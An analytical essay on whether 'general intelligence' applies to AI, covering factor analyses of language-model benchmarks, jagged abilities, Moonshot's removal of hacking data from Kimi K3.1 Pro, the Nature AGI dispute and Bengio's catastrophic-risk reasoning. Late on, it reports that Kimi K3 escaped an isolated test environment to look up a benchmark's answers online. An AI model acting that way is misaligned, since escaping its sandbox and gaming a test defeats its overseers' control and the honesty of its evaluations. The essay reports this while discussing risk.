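The g factor has some bearing on Kelly's trade-offs. If being good at one kind of thinking made people worse at the rest, their scores should correlate negatively. They correlate positively, which *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* treats as evidence against Hoel, who makes Kelly's idea of trade-offs more explicit. But positive correlations are compatible with trade-offs. Households that spend more on housing also tend to spend more on cars, because they are richer, even though no household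 can spend the same pound twice. Similarly, a healthier brain might do better at everything while still having to divide its resources. This does little to support Kelly's prediction, though, since an AI developer can add resources on a scale that no brain can.

### Generality without a single number

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel agree with Kelly that intelligence doesn't fit on a single scale, but they still think general intelligence is real. They understand it as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many settings. They argue that scoring this breadth would require sorting every cognitive task into types, weighting the types, measuring the system on each and combining the results. A system might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another that is equally plausible. It is also unclear which tasks to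 include. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and leaving it out would ignore a huge part of human thought, yet there is no clear reason to group it with verbal puzzles.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel nevertheless accept that chess programs and driverless cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They are right to accept this, because some comparisons are clear even without a single measure. Doctors have no single number for health, but they would agree that a marathon runner with asthma and an office worker with a bad back are both healthier than a patient in intensive care. They might disagree over which of the first two is healthier, but nobody concludes from such hard cases that there is no such thing as health.

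One kind of task is therefore a poor basis for judging a whole system. Neither a high IQ score nor a bizarre mistake shows how broadly capable a language model is. Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after a change no human would notice, and critics take this as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people in ways that might look just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them.

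They call AI "strange intelligence" because they expect it to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unlike any person's. They think this is much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything, because machines and brains work so differently that humans will probably keep some advantages. It is reasonable to guess that gaps will remain, but that gives little indication of how large they will be or whether they will matter.

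In *Complementary Intelligence*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2026) goes further and calls talk of a single-dimensional intelligence "actively harmful" for understanding both people and machines. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that a split over this issue lies behind many disputes about AI. Realists believe intelligence is one universal capacity that science can discover and that lets researchers rank different systems, while pluralists believe it is many capacities, each tied to its own setting. For example, a desert ant finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, a method that would fail badly in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem of planning a route in different ways, but a pluralist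 would say that "planning a route" is a human category and the ant is doing something else.

According to Oldenburg and colleagues, when larger models improve at many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better pattern-matching on tests that people chose. Psychologists divide in a similar way over whether g is a real capacity or a useful statistical construct. One of the main examples is weak because it contrasts a 2023 paper that found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 with a critique Melanie Mitchell published in 2021, before GPT-4 existed. The labels also fit some people badly. The researchers cite Chollet's ARC puzzles as a realist project, but Chollet considers humans highly specialised and rejects universal intelligence as a goal. The researchers allow for intermediate positions, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to hold one.

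The strongest pluralists would reject even the example of A, B and C, because it assumes that the same list of abilities applies to every system. Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate this view with arithmetic, where a language model's answers may match a person's even though it reaches them by a quite different process. But results can be compared even when the processes differ. We can check whether an invoice adds up, or who won a chess game, without knowing how the people or systems involved think.

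Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that if pluralists count every strategy that works in its own setting as intelligent, then almost every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how efficient a system is or how dangerous it is to other agents. They report that realists worry most about superintelligence, while pluralists worry most about narrower harms such as job losses and misinformation. But a pluralist who asks how dangerous a system is to other agents could reach the same answer as a realist without ranking its intelligence.

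## What AI systems show, and whether the case for AI risk needs the concept

Realists think abilities have a common source, so they expect an AI system that gets better at mathematics to get better at law and programming too. Pluralists think abilities are separate, so they expect developers to have to work on each one. To test this, researchers have searched language models' test scores for a common factor, as Spearman did with pupils' marks in French and English.

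### Scores that rise together

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, whereas people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores. In people, the general factor, g, usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

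Later studies support this finding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a stronger factor in 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an even stronger one in a much smaller sample. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the first factor's share at almost 70%, but also reports up to three factors larger than chance would produce.

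| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, without the time trend | 19 | 5 | 77% |

Newer language models beat older ones at nearly everything, so even unrelated abilities would correlate across models from several different years, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. To correct for this in the last row, Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each test. All ten correlations between the five tests stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. When every pair of K tests correlates at r, the first factor's share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K, which gives 77% for these five.

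So release dates don't explain everything. But a company with more money and chips can outspend its rivals on every ability in the same month, which would also produce positive correlations. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or learned achievement, and none of their tests measured spatial ability.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models. They warn that many leaderboard entries are lightly modified versions of a few base models, so the entries are far from being thousands of independent cases. They settled on a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, and found that as models get larger, gains on one benchmark can come with losses on another.

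Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

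He also subtracts the general factor and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialisation. With five tests, arithmetic alone would produce an average of about −0.25. The tests have nearly equal weight in the general factor, so what is left of each model's scores adds up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others.

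Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers a wider range of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and finds that the first component accounts for about half the variance. It calls the second, much smaller component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. These models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

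Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce these results. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers fund all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its 2024 and 2025 models exceptional at mathematics. On the other hand, Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, which is not far below the 0.79 within categories.

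### A model with hacking data removed

A better way to tell the two worlds apart is to stop training one ability and see whether it improves anyway. The Chinese company Moonshot came close to doing this with Kimi K3.1 Pro when it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. Moonshot released it through its own apps in October 2026 and promised to let anyone download the full model by 4 November.

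It then tested the model on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version that Moonshot trained without the removal solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 percentage points of improvement over K3, or about five-sixths.

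Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the ability to hack came with broad training in coding. That would favour the deep world, at least for neighbouring skills. But Maier also reports that Moonshot had traced the improvement to security-related text in the training data and to the model's practice on security exercises. If these were the main cause, removing them should have eliminated most of the gain. It didn't, so either general coding practice teaches most of what an attacker needs, or the removal missed a lot.

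The filter could easily have missed a lot. Bug reports and software patches explain how programs fail, often without mentioning attacks, so a filter looking for attack material might leave them in. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training, after K3 had learned from whatever security material its original data contained. The more of this material K3 was trained on, the weaker its 81% is as evidence of transfer from ordinary programming.

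The removal also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which is a larger effect than a fall of 9.5 points suggests. Even with perfect filtering, the result would be weak evidence about distant skills, since hacking is much closer to programming than diplomacy is. It is still fair evidence that a developer can't keep an ability out of a model just by leaving out the most obvious training material.

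### Breadth and jaggedness

Kimi K3.1 Pro is another example of how broad a single model can be. It solved 65.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test for coding agents, and scored 92.7% on writing design code to recreate three-dimensional objects from pictures. Moonshot reports that it had the best result of any model on a test of financial analysis from scanned documents. In one long project, it worked on a simulated human body that collapsed within seconds. It got the body to walk for 11.2 seconds and corrected 36 errors in the mechanics of the shoulder muscles. But Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of task, so this breadth is compatible with a contingent world.

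Current systems are also jagged, meaning they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that look no harder. Haznitrama and colleagues, who found one of the strongest general factors, also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain any. In one version of this test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when given only a picture of the boxes, and 0.989 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information. People did well with pictures alone. Pattern puzzles were harder for people in writing than in pictures, while the reverse tended to be true for the models.

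These were mostly 2025 models, and newer ones may have closed some of the gaps. The study still shows that a strong general factor and jaggedness can exist together. Like g, the factor reflects only differences among those tested, so a weakness that every model shares won't show up in it.

Results on Chollet's ARC puzzles are similar. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) found that models with higher scores on the first two versions of ARC did not always have higher ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. Votes can reward a pleasant style, so this is weak evidence against ARC as a test of reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on their picture puzzles correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the second version, but at only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks. The first figure comes from six models, but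 it fits the idea that reasoning about unfamiliar images is partly a separate ability.

### The dispute in Nature

In February 2026, Nature published a commentary by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist who argue that current AI already has general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case. They start from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say that people can recognise clear cases on either side, such as humans and pocket calculators. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, and the four writers want the same standard for machines.

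They don't answer Gopnik, though. They assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does as "too disconnected from most AI discourse", in a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes in the comments on Daily Nous. They also don't count slow learning against intelligence, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, would reject this.

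Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, objects in the same comments that a large enough table of questions and answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He thinks it matters whether a system produces its answers in roughly the way people do. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a reply to claims of this kind, makes the related argument that they confuse performance on individual, often well-known tasks with intelligence as a whole, and that they depend on redefining AGI.

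The reply is right that a list of impressive results doesn't establish breadth. But it also acknowledges that language models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics, and they can't have memorised those solutions because nobody had found them before. What statistical approximation can do doesn't depend on whether it deserves the name "intelligence". For example, if Maudlin's table contained working attacks on new software, it would break into the same computers as an intelligent hacker.

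Leading researchers disagree in much the same way. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, though they still cannot learn from experience (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*). LeCun denies that today's language models are intelligent, because he reserves the word for solving new problems without prior training.

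### Danger without full generality

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written after the release of GPT-4, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that an AI need not be "completely general" or surpass humans at every task to become a major threat. The skills that matter most include strategic reasoning, persuasion, hacking and research into new technologies. An AI that is good with language but can't control robots could still pay or manipulate people to do physical work for it.

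Bengio estimates the risk from four statements, each of which assumes no major change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford. "Superhuman" here means better than humans at a vast array of tasks.
- B: if A is true, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and gives it dangerous goals.
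- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). With made-up probabilities of 50% for A, 20% each for B and C, and 80% for D, the risk is 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.2, or 3.6%. Someone who rejects the concept of general intelligence can argue that A is unlikely, but can't dismiss A as meaningless, because it is about performance on tasks.

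Bengio also says that even a virus could destroy humanity. A virus is a poor comparison for an AI that pursues unintended goals and resists attempts to stop it, because such an AI would need several abilities at once, including planning and either hacking or persuasion, though it wouldn't need to write good novels or fold laundry. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs help with only one of these abilities. Moonshot acted on that kind of danger when it removed the hacking data amid growing fears about AI-powered attacks, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported. Moonshot needed a test of hacking to do this, but it didn't need a theory of intelligence.

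The best reply to Bengio is that uneven abilities leave weaknesses people can exploit. Suppose an AI succeeds 99% of the time at nine of a plan's ten steps but only 30% of the time at the last. Its average success rate is 92%, but the whole plan works only 27% of the time. Defenders who know about the weak step can concentrate on it, much as ordinary players found ways to beat OpenAI Five. Some models are also erratic. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on an easy picture version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs.

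A jagged AI's weaknesses are a real reason to doubt that it could easily take over the world, but only for as long as they limit what it can do. An AI can hire people or use other software for the steps it does badly, and its developers have a strong incentive to fix its weaknesses. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in hacking and mathematics. Moonshot had announced K3 in mid-July 2026, and its poor hacking was reassuring for only about three months, until K3.1 Pro arrived. K3 wasn't harmless in the meantime. In August, it escaped from an isolated test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

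Jaggedness also makes forecasts from a single scale unreliable. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. Hardy and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistent the effect of model size is across groups of models. The consistency was 0.97 for the general factor but only 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores. A sound forecast of general progress could therefore still be a bad guide to a particular ability.

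That is a good argument against using a single curve to predict when dangerous abilities will arrive, but it gives no reason to expect them later. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, the score on Moonshot's own test of long coding projects rose from about 56 to 61, while the hacking score rose from 33.3% to 81%. The two tests use different units, but someone who watched only the coding score would have had little warning of the jump in the hacking score.

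### Proposals to drop the term

Some critics want to stop using the term "AGI". In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) argues that no definition works. His best candidate is a system that does 90% of economically important tasks, apart from physical ones, about as well and as cheaply as an average professional. But machines took over copying manuscripts and checking spelling long ago, and people moved on to other work. He says that if the definition refers to whatever tasks matter at the time, humanity has already reached AGI several times.

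Togelius considers fixing the list at the tasks that mattered in January 2025, but objects that this would give AGI a different meaning the next year. But a fixed list is an advantage for a forecast, because it lets people check later whether the forecast came true. Togelius also wants more discussion of how AI could transform society, as long as people name the abilities they mean, which Bengio's argument mostly does already.

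Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals instead of a single general one. They list eight different things that researchers mean by generality, from the variety of tasks a system can do to its performance on data it hasn't seen before. They also describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is "Generality Debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for and whether it is worth building.

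Following Togelius's advice would change how people describe the danger from a system that can plan, hack and persuade, but it would not change the system. If AI companies followed the advice of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues and built tools for particular purposes, fewer such systems might exist.
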